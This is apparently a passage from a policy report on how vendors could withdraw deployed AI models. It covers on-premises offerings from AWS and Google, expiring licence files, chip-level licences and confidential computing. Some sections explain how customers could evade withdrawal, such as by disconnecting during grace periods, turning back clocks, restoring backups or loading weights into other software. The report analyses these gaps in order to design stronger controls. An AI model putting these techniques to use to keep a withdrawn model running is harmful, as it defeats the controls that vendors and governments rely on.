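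Part of the difference comes from how hard Apple pushes updates. *Considerations for New iOS Versions* (Smith, 2025) records which iOS versions people had when they downloaded Smith's apps. The share with iOS 18 reached around 60 per cent on the launch weekend, fell to 40 and then rose slowly. It jumped to about 80 per cent at the end of November, when Apple turned on automatic updates for most people. iOS 27's big gain in November 2026 would fit the same pattern. The table shows Apple's ordinary pace, and in an emergency Apple could presumably move faster by turning on automatic updates at once.

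Neither set of figures shows how many copies are on devices that stay offline, which are the most likely to keep a withdrawn model for good. Apple counted iPhones and iPads that used its App Store on a particular day, and TelemetryDeck relies on apps that send it data.

There are no comparable figures on how fast new versions of Gemini Nano and Phi Silica replace old ones, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose that 1 per cent of ten million devices never update, and that half of the old copies remaining on the other devices are replaced every ten days. About 1.3 million old copies would be left after 30 days and about 120,000 after 90. After a year there would be 100,000, all on the devices that never update. Faster downloads would reduce the 30-day and 90-day figures but not the 100,000.

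## Proprietary models in the customer's own data centre

Banks, ministries and energy companies can run a proprietary model in their own buildings under several arrangements, and vendors call nearly all of them "on-premises". The term describes only where the machine is. One vendor may be able to shut the model down, while another can rely only on the customer's promise to stop using it.

### Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories

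AWS, Amazon's cloud division, launched AI Factories in December 2025 and promised that customers would not have to negotiate separate contracts with the companies that make the models (AWS, 2025). AWS added Claude a year later and now lists OpenAI's models next to it on the product's page.

Setting up a Factory takes about three to six months once the room is ready. After that, the customer's engineers do little work on the machines. AWS states in its FAQ that only its own personnel may operate the infrastructure and the services on it, so AWS also handles updates.

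Suppose a bank has an AI Factory. The bank's administrator decides which accounts may use it. When an employee sends a prompt, it goes to Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs Claude on chips in the bank's building, so neither the prompt nor the answer has to leave the building. But the bank manages the Factory through the website and programming interfaces of a "parent region", one of the groups of data centres that make up AWS's public cloud.

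The bank can choose only from the models the vendors offer in its country. Judging by the announcements, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are offered everywhere. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reported that Claude Fable would be available only in a limited number of regions. New models reach the Factories when they appear in AWS's ordinary regions, according to Cornelißen.

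Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) mentions that AWS had to meet security requirements set by Anthropic. A Claude model can therefore be installed in a customer's data centre only if both AWS and Anthropic agree, and presumably either company could later stop supplying it.

### Reading the data and stopping the service

AWS advertises the Factories mainly on privacy. It says its Nitro hardware gives AWS staff no way to log in to the machines that run a customer's work or to read their memory. Customers can also hold the encryption keys to their own data, even outside AWS. Cornelißen looked for an independent test of the claim that no operator has access and found none.

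Even if the claim is true, it covers only what AWS can see. AWS can stop a model without reading any prompts. It could block requests for that model in Bedrock, take the model off the machines or shut the machines down. AWS has not described a procedure for doing any of this in an AI Factory. But it already has access to the machines, because it delivers firmware updates and bug fixes to them while they are running.

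A withdrawal might resemble the one in June 2026, when a US government directive led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer. Amazon names Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company, among the firms looking to bring Claude on-premises. If Petrobras did so and a similar order arrived, Anthropic would have to ask AWS to act, because it can't enter the Bedrock accounts itself. AWS would presumably block the model in Petrobras's data centre as it would in its own, perhaps on the same day, and Petrobras would still have the machines but be unable to use the model.

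The customer supplies the power, so it can always stop the model. Keeping the model running against AWS's wishes would be much harder. The customer would have to keep out AWS's staff and block its remote management, and Bedrock would have to keep responding to requests without them.

A government might have more success in keeping Claude running. AWS is willing to agree on the nationality and security clearance of on-site staff. If the host country ordered those staff not to shut Claude down, they could have to choose between obeying their employer and obeying the law. AWS could still try to withdraw Claude through the parent region, but that region may be in the same country and subject to the same order.

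### If the link to AWS goes down

Business Quarter points out that the service still depends on AWS's public cloud even when the model runs locally. AWS keeps the "data plane", the part of the system that does the customer's work, inside the building, but the tools for managing it depend on the parent region.

AWS does not explain in its answers to customers what happens to Claude if someone cuts the cable. Cloud companies often design their services so that existing work keeps running when the management tools fail. If AWS has done that here, Claude might keep answering for hours or even weeks. But Bedrock may need to check each user's permissions with the parent region, in which case Claude would stop quite soon.

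Whether Claude keeps running without its link to AWS makes a big difference to withdrawal. If it does, a customer that expects to lose the model could disconnect first and keep using it for some time. Otherwise, disconnecting would only end the customer's access sooner.

AWS should publish how long the model can run without a connection. A hospital needs the figure to plan for a broken cable, and a government that wants a dangerous model stopped needs it to know how long it might have to wait.

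AWS also does not say in those answers who decides when an old version of Claude retires, what happens to the weights when a customer leaves, or whether anyone confirms that they are gone. Because AWS installs and runs the equipment, it will probably wipe or remove it, leaving the customer little opportunity to keep a copy of the weights. But that is a guess based on how the service works, and a government customer with strict rules about equipment leaving its building might insist on a different arrangement.

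### Gemini on the customer's own machine

Google's rival product, Google Distributed Cloud, comes in a connected version, which keeps a link to Google, and an air-gapped version, which does not. When Google released Gemini on it in August 2025, the air-gapped version was generally available and the connected version was still in preview, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

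In the connected form, the customer supplies the hardware, which must be a particular configuration that Google has certified. Each deployment is a single machine. Google manages the software, including new versions. The models run inside what Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* calls confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their contents in memory so that even the hardware's owner cannot read them.

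The machine also needs a constant internet connection, which Google Cloud requires for remote attestation. In this process, the chip sends a signed statement about the software it is running, to show that nobody has tampered with the software around the model. A customer therefore can't take the machine offline and expect everything to keep working.

It is uncertain how long Gemini would keep running without the connection. Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* explains that a connected cluster, a group of machines that Google's software manages together, keeps running its work for up to seven days after losing its link. If this general rule covers Gemini, a customer that disconnected would have the model for at most a week. If a missed attestation stops the model, it might last only minutes.

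Google designed this mode for accidents, such as an internet failure or a badly configured firewall. But a customer that deliberately blocks the messages may look the same to Google as one with a faulty firewall, so any grace period for accidents will also be available to customers that refuse to cooperate. Seven days seems a reasonable compromise for most flaws, but it would be a long time if people were using the model to attack a power grid.

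Google's first preview had another time limit, apparently by accident. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) list as a known issue that service account keys, which a customer's programs use to obtain permission to reach the model, expired after 14 days. The customer then had to generate a new one. If Google could refuse new keys, it could cut off those programs within about two weeks, though the notes do not present the expiry as a means of control.

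Customers also could not switch off the service through the software. They had to contact their Google representative to do so, although they could presumably still disconnect the machine's power.

Google may well have as much control as AWS, even though Google's customer owns the hardware. The customer depends on Google for the software and on a constant connection, so it can lose the model whenever Google decides to stop supplying it. Google does not make clear in its guides to the connected form what the customer must delete when the supply ends, or whether anyone checks.

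### Gemini behind an air gap

Google supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version (Google Cloud). By April 2025 the US government had authorised this version for secret and top secret work (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). Early users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud included Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

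Even behind an air gap, Google has more than a contract to rely on for Gemini, because its own operators run the machines. Google sells the air-gapped product in two versions, one operated by Google and the other by the customer. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* limit Gemini and the other generative models on its main AI platform to the Google-operated version. The customer sends prompts through an interface and gets the answers, but receives no licence to the models themselves and may not download any part of them.

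Google cannot send commands to an air-gapped copy of Gemini, but it can tell the operators to stop the model, and they can bring in a replacement if the site's security procedures allow it. This might take a few days, depending mostly on how long the site needs to inspect anything that comes in from outside.

The weakness is that these operators work in the customer's building. If the customer wants to keep the model, it can refuse to let them in or forbid them to touch the machines, and a defence ministry has guards to enforce that. Google would then have only its legal rights to rely on. Nobody from Google would be maintaining the system, which might keep running for a long time or fail at the first serious fault.

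Google has also limited its own grounds for immediate suspension. Under the terms, it may suspend a customer's use of some or all of the AI services if the customer fails to protect the models properly, or if Google suspects the customer of building a competing product, trying to extract parts of a model, or making a generative service available to people under 18. These grounds all concern the customer's conduct, and the terms give Google no equally explicit right to suspend Gemini if it finds something wrong with the model.

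The main agreement, which these terms supplement, may well give Google the right to withdraw a faulty model from a customer that has done nothing wrong. If it does not, the customer could dispute the withdrawal. By contrast, Google may suspend or discontinue anything it offers as a preview at any time without notice.

When the service ends, the customer must stop using Google's models and delete them from the hardware, its own systems and any other system it can reach. This makes sense as a precaution even though the customer was never allowed to download the models, because the hardware is inside the customer's building and a copy could have ended up in a backup.

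Models that a customer has retrained on its own data are a harder case. Google counts these as Google models and owns the rights in them, so the customer has to delete them too. But Google also promises not to access them, even after the agreement ends. The promise is sensible, because a customer may have trained such a model on medical records or intelligence reports. But it also means that Google can't easily look for leftover copies and has to rely more on the customer's word that the models were deleted.

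### Software that the customer runs under licence

Google's terms for the customer-operated version of the air-gapped product are closer to an ordinary software licence. They don't cover Gemini, but they show how a vendor can try to keep some control over software it can't reach. The customer must download and install each new release within 30 days of Google announcing it.

Suppose Google discovers a flaw on 1 March and announces a corrected release on 10 March. The contract allows the customer to wait until 9 April to install it, by which time the flawed version will have run for 39 days after the discovery. If the customer misses that deadline, the flawed version keeps running. Google disclaims liability for any harm that results, which gives the customer a reason to hurry but does not protect other people whom the flaw might hurt.

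Google must normally give a year's notice before it stops maintaining a version. It may stop sooner and require the customer to upgrade to deal with a "material security risk", avoid an infringement claim or comply with the law. If a vendor used this wording for a language model, the meaning of "security risk" could be disputed. A model that proved good at writing malicious software would endanger other people's computers, while the customer's own system might be secure. The vendor would probably call that a security risk, and a customer that depended on the model could reasonably disagree. A government order would be much clearer, since the vendor could cite its duty to comply with the law.

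When the subscription ends, the customer must stop using the software and delete all copies, of which there may be several because Google allows a reasonable number of backups. A reseller must not pass on copies without Google's specific instructions and has to send customers to Google's download site. That should give Google a fairly good record of who has obtained the software, but not of what they did with it afterwards.

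Mistral and Cohere sell language models that customers can run themselves. The vendor can refuse to supply new versions, but it cannot replace the existing copy without the customer's staff, who install any updates. To stop that copy remotely, the vendor would need a built-in check, such as a licence file with an end date. Each contract determines whether the customer must delete the weights when it ends, how quickly, and with what proof.

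The contract could also let the customer keep the model, much as IBM lets existing customers go on using a withdrawn one. A bank that has spent two years building its fraud checks around one model would have good reason to ask for this. A vendor that agreed would give up its right to withdraw that copy, so it should at least make an exception for dangerous flaws.

### Checking that a copy is gone

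Google's air-gapped terms require the customer to delete the models but include no procedure for checking that it has done so. The terms do refer to provisions on "Reporting Verification" in the main agreement, which apply to the customer's security duties. Those duties include restricting who can copy the models, keeping access logs and tracking custody of storage media. A customer that has kept these records properly will know where the copies are when it has to delete them. If Google wants evidence of the deletion itself, it will need some other provision of the main agreement.

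A simple addition would be a certificate, signed by a named person, that lists the machines and backups from which the customer has deleted the model. Most leftover copies are probably the result of carelessness, and a person who has to sign such a list is likely to search for them properly first. A certificate would do little against a determined government, or any other customer that wants to keep a secret copy, because it would sign a false one.

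An inspection would be stronger evidence, but many customers chose an on-premises model because they didn't want outsiders near their systems. An intelligence agency would probably refuse to let a vendor's auditor search its backups. Its own inspectors could do the search and report the result, if the vendor was willing to trust them.

The table shows how the six acts of withdrawal apply to each offer. "Unknown" marks what the vendors' documents described above leave open. For Mistral and Cohere, the unknown answers depend on the customer's contract or on checks that the vendor may have built in.

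| Act | Claude in an AWS AI Factory | Gemini, connected | Gemini, air-gapped | Google's customer-operated software | Mistral and Cohere, run by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new copies | AWS or Anthropic can | Google can | Google can | Google can | The vendor can |
| Replacing | AWS can | Google can, over the link | Google's operators can, if the site lets them | The customer must, within 30 days of notice | The customer can; any deadline is unknown |
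| Restricting | AWS probably can, through Bedrock | Google probably can | Google's operators probably can, if the site lets them | Google has the right in certain cases; its technical means are unknown | Unknown |
| Stopping | AWS can while the link works; unknown if someone cuts it | Google probably can; how long a disconnected copy lasts is unknown | Google's operators can, if the site lets them | The customer can; Google's technical means are unknown | The customer can; the vendor's means are unknown |
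| Deleting | Unknown, though AWS probably would | Unknown | The customer must at the end; the operators' part is unknown | The customer must at the end | Unknown |
| Confirming | Unknown | Unknown | No check in the service terms; the main agreement is unknown | No check in the service terms; the main agreement is unknown | Unknown |

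## Licences that expire

A vendor can stop a copy of its model on a customer's own server without a network link or help from the customer's staff if, before delivery, it set up the software that runs the model to require a licence with an end date. To withdraw the model, the vendor stops issuing new licences and waits for the last one to run out.

### Why revocation fails offline

To revoke a licence, the vendor has to get a message to the machine. For example, the software might check the licence with the vendor's server each day and stop if it has been revoked. If the customer blocks the connection, or the machine is air-gapped, the message never arrives and the software keeps running. An expiring licence ends at a limit the vendor set beforehand, so the machine needs only a clock, or a counter if the limit is an amount of use. The software eventually stops even if the vendor can't reach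 the machine.

Directus, which makes a content management platform, tells customers that it cannot reach copies running offline. If it suspends or cancels an offline copy's licence, the decision takes effect only when that licence expires. Someone also has to install each new licence by hand.

Vendors sometimes rely on expiry even when the machine is online. According to the *Licence lifecycle* for grith, a software tool with a paid tier, the program requests a new licence every day. If the server refuses because the company has revoked the customer's permission, the program keeps the old licence until it expires, so that nobody loses features in the middle of their work. This is considerate to customers whose payment has failed, but it would be a poor rule for a model with a dangerous flaw.

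### A licence file from issue to refusal

Speechmatics sells speech-recognition models that customers can run themselves in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. The sample licence in Speechmatics' *Licensing* is a short text file that names the customer and the contract, lists the features and languages the customer may use, and gives a start date of 24 October 2022 and an end date of 16 October 2024. It also includes a token, a string of characters that carries the vendor's digital signature.

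A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the contents of the licence. The software contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. If a customer changed 2024 to 2034 in the signed terms, the signature would no longer match. The software can therefore check a licence without contacting the vendor.

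A typical licence goes through these steps:

1. The vendor writes the licence, signs it and sends it to the customer.
2. The customer copies the file to the server, by hand if there is an air gap.
3. When the software starts, it checks the signature and compares the end date with the server's clock. In a sample log in Speechmatics' *Troubleshooting*, this takes about four milliseconds, and the software loads the speech model only afterwards.
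4. Before the licence runs out, the vendor issues another with a later date, and the customer replaces the file.
5. If the customer has no valid licence, the software exits as soon as it starts. Another sample log shows a licence that ran out 36 hours earlier, and the customer has to ask Speechmatics for a new one.

How long a copy can run after its licence expires depends on how often the software checks the licence. Speechmatics describes a check at start-up. Its container for recorded audio shuts down after each job, so it repeats the check for every recording. The container for live speech stays on, and if start-up is the only check, a copy started the day before the licence expired could run until the next restart. By contrast, grith checks the date every hour.

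Speechmatics also requires customers to keep their own copies of the containers instead of downloading them each time, according to its *Accessing images*. Removing a faulty model from the download site would therefore not affect the copies customers already use. To stop those copies working, Speechmatics would have to refuse the customers new licences.

### How long a withdrawn copy keeps working

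Suppose each licence lasts L days and the customer installs a new one every R days, where R is at most L. The vendor then decides to withdraw the model and stops issuing licences. The customer's copy will work for another L days if the licence was renewed that morning, but only L − R days if the next renewal was due that day. If the decision is equally likely to fall on any day between renewals, the copy will work for another L − R/2 days on average.

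A network failure can stop new licences from reaching a customer the vendor still wants to supply. In the worst case, the network fails just before a renewal, when the old licence has L − R days left. The vendor can therefore promise every customer that the model will keep running through an outage of up to L − R days, but no longer.

A withdrawn copy will always keep running for at least as long as the longest outage the vendor has promised customers their copies can run through. The machine cannot distinguish a refusal to renew the licence from a lost connection, so it must allow the same time for both.

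Many vendors also let the software keep working for a grace period after the end date. A grace period of G days has the same effect on these figures as making each licence G days longer.

| Licence terms | How long a withdrawn copy lasts | Average | Outage that every loyal customer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 30, R = 10 | 20 to 30 days | 25 days | 20 days |
| The same, with 7 days' grace | 27 to 37 days | 32 days | 27 days |
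| L = R = 365 | 0 to 365 days | 182.5 days | 0 days |
| The same, with 30 days' grace | 30 to 395 days | 212.5 days | 30 days |

A yearly licence that the customer renews on its last day works badly for both vendor and customer. The vendor may have to wait a year for a withdrawal to take effect, and a customer whose internet connection fails on renewal day loses the model at once. Renewing a month early would give the customer about 30 days to restore the connection, but the vendor might still have to wait the whole year.

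More frequent renewal helps the vendor if the vendor also shortens the licence. Suppose a vendor promises customers that the model will run for at least 20 days after their last chance to renew. A 30-day licence renewed every 10 days meets that promise, but a withdrawn copy may keep running for 30 days. A 21-day licence renewed daily also meets it, and limits a withdrawn copy to 21 days. Software can handle daily renewal on a connected machine, but at an air-gapped site even a 10-day cycle requires someone to bring in a file 36 times a year.

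An air-gapped site has an outage when nobody can bring in a file, perhaps because of a security lockdown. A licence is a small text file, so the difficulty is mostly getting approval to bring it in. A margin of a few weeks should be enough for most sites, though a submarine might need months.

### The periods vendors use

grith issues paid licences for 32 days and renews them daily, so a withdrawn copy would keep its paid features for 31 or 32 days. The default grace period could add up to three days. For air-gapped contracts, grith turns off automatic renewal and extends the grace period to as much as 30 days. When everything has run out, the program drops to its free version instead of stopping.

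Microsoft offers some of its AI models in "disconnected containers" that run without an internet connection. These specialised models transcribe speech, translate text or read documents, but a licence check would work the same way for a large language model. Microsoft accepts only strategic customers and partners with a good reason to work offline. Customers pay for a full year in advance.

To set up a container from Microsoft, the customer first runs it with an internet connection and downloads a licence file. The container will not run with that file after its expiry date. If the file covers the whole year the customer has paid for, L and R are both about 365 days. If Microsoft discovered a serious flaw a month after renewal, an isolated customer could keep using the model for another eleven months.

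Microsoft could do little in the meantime without the customer's help. Approved customers choose when to update their containers, and the software records usage on the customer's own disk, where Microsoft can't see it until someone sends the records. A year is a workable term for financial purposes but far too long to wait to withdraw a dangerous model.

Expiry can also affect customers who have done nothing wrong. *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?* (Ghosh, 2024), a February 2024 post on Microsoft's help forum, concerns a customer who was testing a speech model for an air-gapped site. The software had warned that the licence would expire in three days. Trials may well have shorter licences than full deployments, since Microsoft's published terms exempt them from the usual yearly payment. Three days' warning is useful on a connected machine, but an air-gapped site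 may need longer than that just to approve a new file.

Speechmatics' guides include a sample licence that runs for 723 days and a start-up log showing one that runs for about a year. Customers' real terms may differ. If a customer with a two-year licence renewed only at the end, Speechmatics might have to wait almost two years to stop an isolated copy.

Speechmatics' *Offline usage reporting* requires offline customers to email their usage data, unaltered, by the last working day of each month. The reports are for billing, but they also show Speechmatics which customers are still using a model. If a customer stopped sending them, Speechmatics could refuse to renew its licence. That threat would be stronger if the licence lasted 60 days instead of two years.

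Deepgram, another speech-recognition company, normally checks licences online and tolerates outages for a limited time. Deepgram's *License Proxy* describes a small program in the customer's network that passes licence requests to Deepgram's server. If the server doesn't respond, the proxy repeats the last valid response for a "pre-configured amount of time". After that, the proxy stops approving requests and the speech software shuts down.

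Deepgram does not publish the length of this period, but customers can look up exactly when their own proxy will stop. The software contacts Deepgram regularly, so R is very small. A customer that blocked the connection after hearing of a withdrawal could therefore keep using the model for roughly the whole period. It would have to avoid restarting the proxy, because a new proxy cannot start work without reaching Deepgram.

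Deepgram's arrangement allows much quicker withdrawal than a yearly licence file if the customer stays connected, but it doesn't suit air-gapped sites. For those, Deepgram's *System Maintenance* mentions separate licence files, whose terms the company discusses with each customer. Cartesia, which also sells speech models, likewise replaces its online check with a licence file in air-gapped mode.

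### Getting round the end date

The software compares the licence's end date with a clock that the customer controls. A connected program can get the time from an outside server, but an air-gapped one has to rely on the machine's own clock. A customer could set the date back by a year and keep using the model. Doing this on a busy server would disrupt its logs and scheduled jobs, so a determined customer would probably run the model on a separate machine.

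Customers can try to keep using an expired licence by setting the machine's clock back. The vendor can make this harder by having the software record the latest date it has seen and refuse to run if the clock shows an earlier one. The customer can then restore a backup of the whole machine from before the licence expired. The backup contains the old record as well as the old licence, so the software will accept a clock set to the date of the backup. Signing the record wouldn't help, since the old record also has a genuine signature.

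A more reliable defence needs hardware that restoring a backup cannot reset. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe counters that can only go up and keep their value when the power is off. One design permanently burns a tiny fuse in the chip for each licence. They also discuss clocks built into the hardware. An attacker might slow such a clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply, so the chip could delete its licensing keys if its sensors detected anything abnormal.

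Even with a perfectly reliable clock, an expiry date only stops software that checks it. The weights themselves don't expire, so anyone who can load them into other software can ignore the licence. Whether a customer can do this depends mainly on how well the vendor has protected the weights file.

Microsoft partly closes this gap by encrypting parts of its containers and using the licence file as the key, so someone who copies a container without a licence cannot read all of it. But a customer whose licence has expired has already had the key, which still works after that date. Unless Microsoft protects the key in some further way, only the container's own software enforces the expiry date. The encryption probably protects better against outsiders than against former customers.

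Few companies would go to the trouble of evading expiry. A bank that turned back its clocks to keep using an unlicensed model would be breaking its contract, and its auditors or a disgruntled employee might expose it. Expiry should work well against customers who are careless or reluctant to give up the model but don't want to cheat. It may not stop a government that has its own engineers and a strong reason to keep the model.

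### Short-lived certificates on the web

Websites have the same problem with certificates. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Anyone who steals the certificate's private key can impersonate the site until browsers stop accepting the certificate. The issuer can revoke it, but the revocation only works if it reaches the browser.

Browsers often don't check whether a website's certificate has been revoked, according to DigiCert, which sells certificates. ISRG, the non-profit group behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, also says revocation "doesn't work very well". The web is a useful test because revocation is unreliable there even though nearly all the machines involved are online.

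The industry has responded by making certificates expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, decided to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. The limit for new certificates fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 (Stanford University, *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*). The 47-day limit takes effect in March 2029, and Let's Encrypt plans to reduce its own maximum to 45 days by February 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*).

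Site owners can already choose certificates with much shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* introduced certificates that last 160 hours. If a site renewed one every 72 hours, a thief could use a stolen key for between 88 and 160 hours after the theft, depending on how recently the site had renewed. The site could be sure of keeping a valid certificate through an outage at Let's Encrypt only if the outage lasted less than 88 hours. These certificates include no address where a browser could check for revocation, because they expire so soon.

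Let's Encrypt's short certificates are optional, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that there is no plan to make them the default. They suit sites that have fully automated renewal. Most of the certificates Let's Encrypt issues still last 90 days, which gives the owner of a small site time to notice a problem.

Model vendors could follow this gradual approach by starting with yearly licences, automating renewal wherever there is a connection, and then shortening the period as customers get used to it. At air-gapped sites they couldn't shorten it nearly as much, because each renewal takes somebody's time.

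A visitor's browser checks a website certificate's expiry date against the visitor's own clock, so the site owner gains nothing by turning back the clock on the server. Model licences lack this protection because the customer who runs the model controls both the model and the clock.

### Licences for AI chips

Some researchers want to put the licence check into the chip itself. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed that AI chips require a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. It compared this to the licences that unlock commercial software. The main purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working once its owner could no longer get a key.

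In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) describes a simple licence that expires after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of days. Each licence allows one particular chip to run for a fixed number of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which it works. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

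When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence names that chip, has a higher serial number than any the chip has used, and carries the regulator's signature. The chip then records the serial number as used and adds the licence's cycles to its allowance. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence, and if it finds none, it stays halted.

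The owner of an air-gapped chip could request licences by emailing the chip's identity number to the regulator, then transfer the licence files to it offline. The regulator would withdraw permission by no longer sending licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the same mechanism as a "controllable pause button" that governments or an international body could use to halt large-scale AI development.

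Licences that count a chip's cycles don't need a trustworthy clock, but they have no end date, so an owner can save unused ones for years. Ten of Petrie's licences would run a chip for about 58 days, starting whenever the owner liked. Petrie suggests that regulators should ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a secure clock would solve the problem by allowing each licence to have an end date as well as a cycle limit.

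An owner could reuse a licence by restoring a backup, unless the chip records used licences somewhere the owner can't rewrite. Petrie proposes using spare fuses in the chip for this, but there may be only tens or hundreds of them. If a chip has 50 spare fuses, burns one for each licence and has to work for three years, the regulator could not make licences much shorter than about 22 days.

A chip with no suitable memory could instead send the regulator a new request containing random data every time it starts, and wait for a signed reply. Old replies would not work, so this method is secure against backups. But at an air-gapped site, someone would have to carry a request out and a reply back in after every power cut.

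Petrie thought in 2024 that a basic version could reach existing chips within a year through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. Nvidia's H100 already appeared to have the necessary security features. A year later, O'Gara and colleagues wrote that research on licensing AI chips was still at an early stage, although Intel was selling licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. CNAS warned that existing security features were not usually designed to withstand a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip.

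Chip licences have one clear advantage over licence files for withdrawing a particular model. A chip without a licence won't run the weights in any software, official or otherwise. But it won't run anything else either, so a hospital that lost its chip licences because of one faulty language model would also lose any other models it ran on the same chips. A customer with other chips that don't need a licence could still move the faulty model to those.

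## Whether the holder can keep a working copy

A customer that can load the weights into other software can ignore an expiry date or a duty to delete them. Vendors therefore look for ways to deliver weights that the customer can use but not read.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains why it is difficult to stop the holder from keeping a working copy. Running a model means doing arithmetic on its weights, so the computation needs full access to them. But the model's owner wants to keep the weights secret from everyone else involved, including whoever runs the machine.

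### Encrypted files

The simplest protection is to encrypt the file, so that someone who steals the disk or finds an old backup can't read the weights without the key. Encryption can also make deletion easier, because destroying the only copy of a key makes every backup that needs it unreadable.

The machine still has to decrypt the weights to run them, which leaves them readable in its memory. A server's administrator can usually read that memory, as can the owner of a phone that has been jailbroken (had the manufacturer's restrictions removed). *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting language models on phones, points out that attackers can take the weights from memory if an app only encrypts the model file. File encryption therefore gives poor protection against the person in charge of the machine, though it works well against outsiders.

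### Keys tied to one device

Many computers and phones contain security hardware that can create a pair of keys and never reveal the private key. A vendor can encrypt the model, then encrypt the key that unlocks it so that only this hardware can recover that key. An employee who copies the encrypted model to a home computer then can't open it there.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes licences of this kind for language models on personal computers and office servers. The device produces a signed report about its security hardware. The vendor's licensing server checks the report against the hardware maker's certificates and issues a licence containing the model's key, which only that device can decrypt. The device then loads the weights into memory without saving a readable version to disk. A copy of the file or the licence would not work on another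 machine.

Vinjam and Narukulla describe only a design, with no prototype or test. The scheme as described has no end date and no way to revoke the licence, so a device that has received its key could go on using the model indefinitely. One of their diagrams gives the aim as "Infer Locally Forever", which suits customers but does not allow for withdrawal. A vendor could add an end date fairly easily.

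Vinjam and Narukulla's design has another gap. It accepts several kinds of security hardware, including the TPM, a small chip in most PCs. A TPM can store keys and sign statements, but it cannot run a language model. On a PC with no other protection, the weights would be in ordinary memory, where an administrator could read them.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which Google uses for the connected version of Gemini, protects the weights while the model runs. The processor sets aside a protected area, often a whole virtual machine, and encrypts its memory. Large models also need graphics chips (GPUs), which have supported confidential computing only since 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

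The vendor has to know that the protected area is genuine before it hands over the key. A typical start-up goes like this:

1. The customer's machine starts a protected virtual machine that contains the vendor's software and the encrypted weights.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of that software and signs a statement containing it. This is attestation.
3. A verifier checks the signature, and compares the fingerprint with the one the vendor expects.
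4. The vendor's key server looks at the result and decides whether to release the key. Google Cloud gives a key management system as an example of something that relies on attestation in this way.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

If the customer changed the software to save the weights to an ordinary disk or removed a licence check, the software's fingerprint would change and the key server would not release the key. Confidential computing therefore makes an expiry date much harder to avoid, though the software still needs a clock that the customer can't turn back.

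The vendor can also withdraw the model by refusing to release the key. But a running copy already has the key, so the refusal takes effect only at the next restart, unless the vendor repeats the check before then.

Homomorphic encryption could, in principle, let a computer run a model without ever decrypting the weights. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) estimate that this would multiply running time and file size by up to 10,000. They conclude that confidential computing is currently the only practical protection for a language model in use.

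### The cost of protection

Chrapek and colleagues measured how much this protection slows Meta's Llama 2 models. On Intel processors, it cut the text produced per second by less than 10 per cent and increased the wait for each new piece of text by less than 20 per cent. On a single Nvidia H100 GPU, it reduced speed by 4 to 8 per cent, and the loss shrank as the chip handled more or longer requests.

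Protection slowed larger models more. When a model needed two processors, one of Intel's two protection systems slowed it by 12 to 24 per cent, and the other had overheads of up to 230 per cent. Protection also slows models split across GPUs, because the H100 doesn't protect its direct links to other GPUs and protected data has to take a slower route through the main processor. Between protected machines with one H100 each, data moved at about 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 without protection.

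The GPU tests used a model with 7 billion parameters on one chip, so they provide little evidence of the performance loss for the largest models, which need many chips. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" from its newest generation, Rubin, but that is the seller's own description.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 per cent and gives it as the reason most models in use today run without confidential computing. Going without it may be sensible for a developer using a data centre it trusts, but would make little sense for one placing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars on a customer's machine.

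### How Google protects Gemini

Google Cloud specifies a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs for the connected version of Gemini, and a Google technician sets up the software at the customer's site. The customer also needs a subscription to an Intel service that supports attestation, so Intel has to keep vouching for the machine.

After that, the machine and Google exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines running Gemini shut down until it resumes. Google generally lets a disconnected cluster keep working for up to seven days, but a customer that disconnected to keep Gemini could use it for only about half an hour.

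A network fault of 31 minutes has the same effect, so Google's control makes the service less reliable for honest customers. A bank could add a second internet connection, but the rule might be unworkable for a ship or a remote mine.

Some customers can't accept a permanent connection. In April 2026 the American cloud company Cirrascale announced that it would offer Gemini on a single server, either connected or air-gapped. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the model is stored only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

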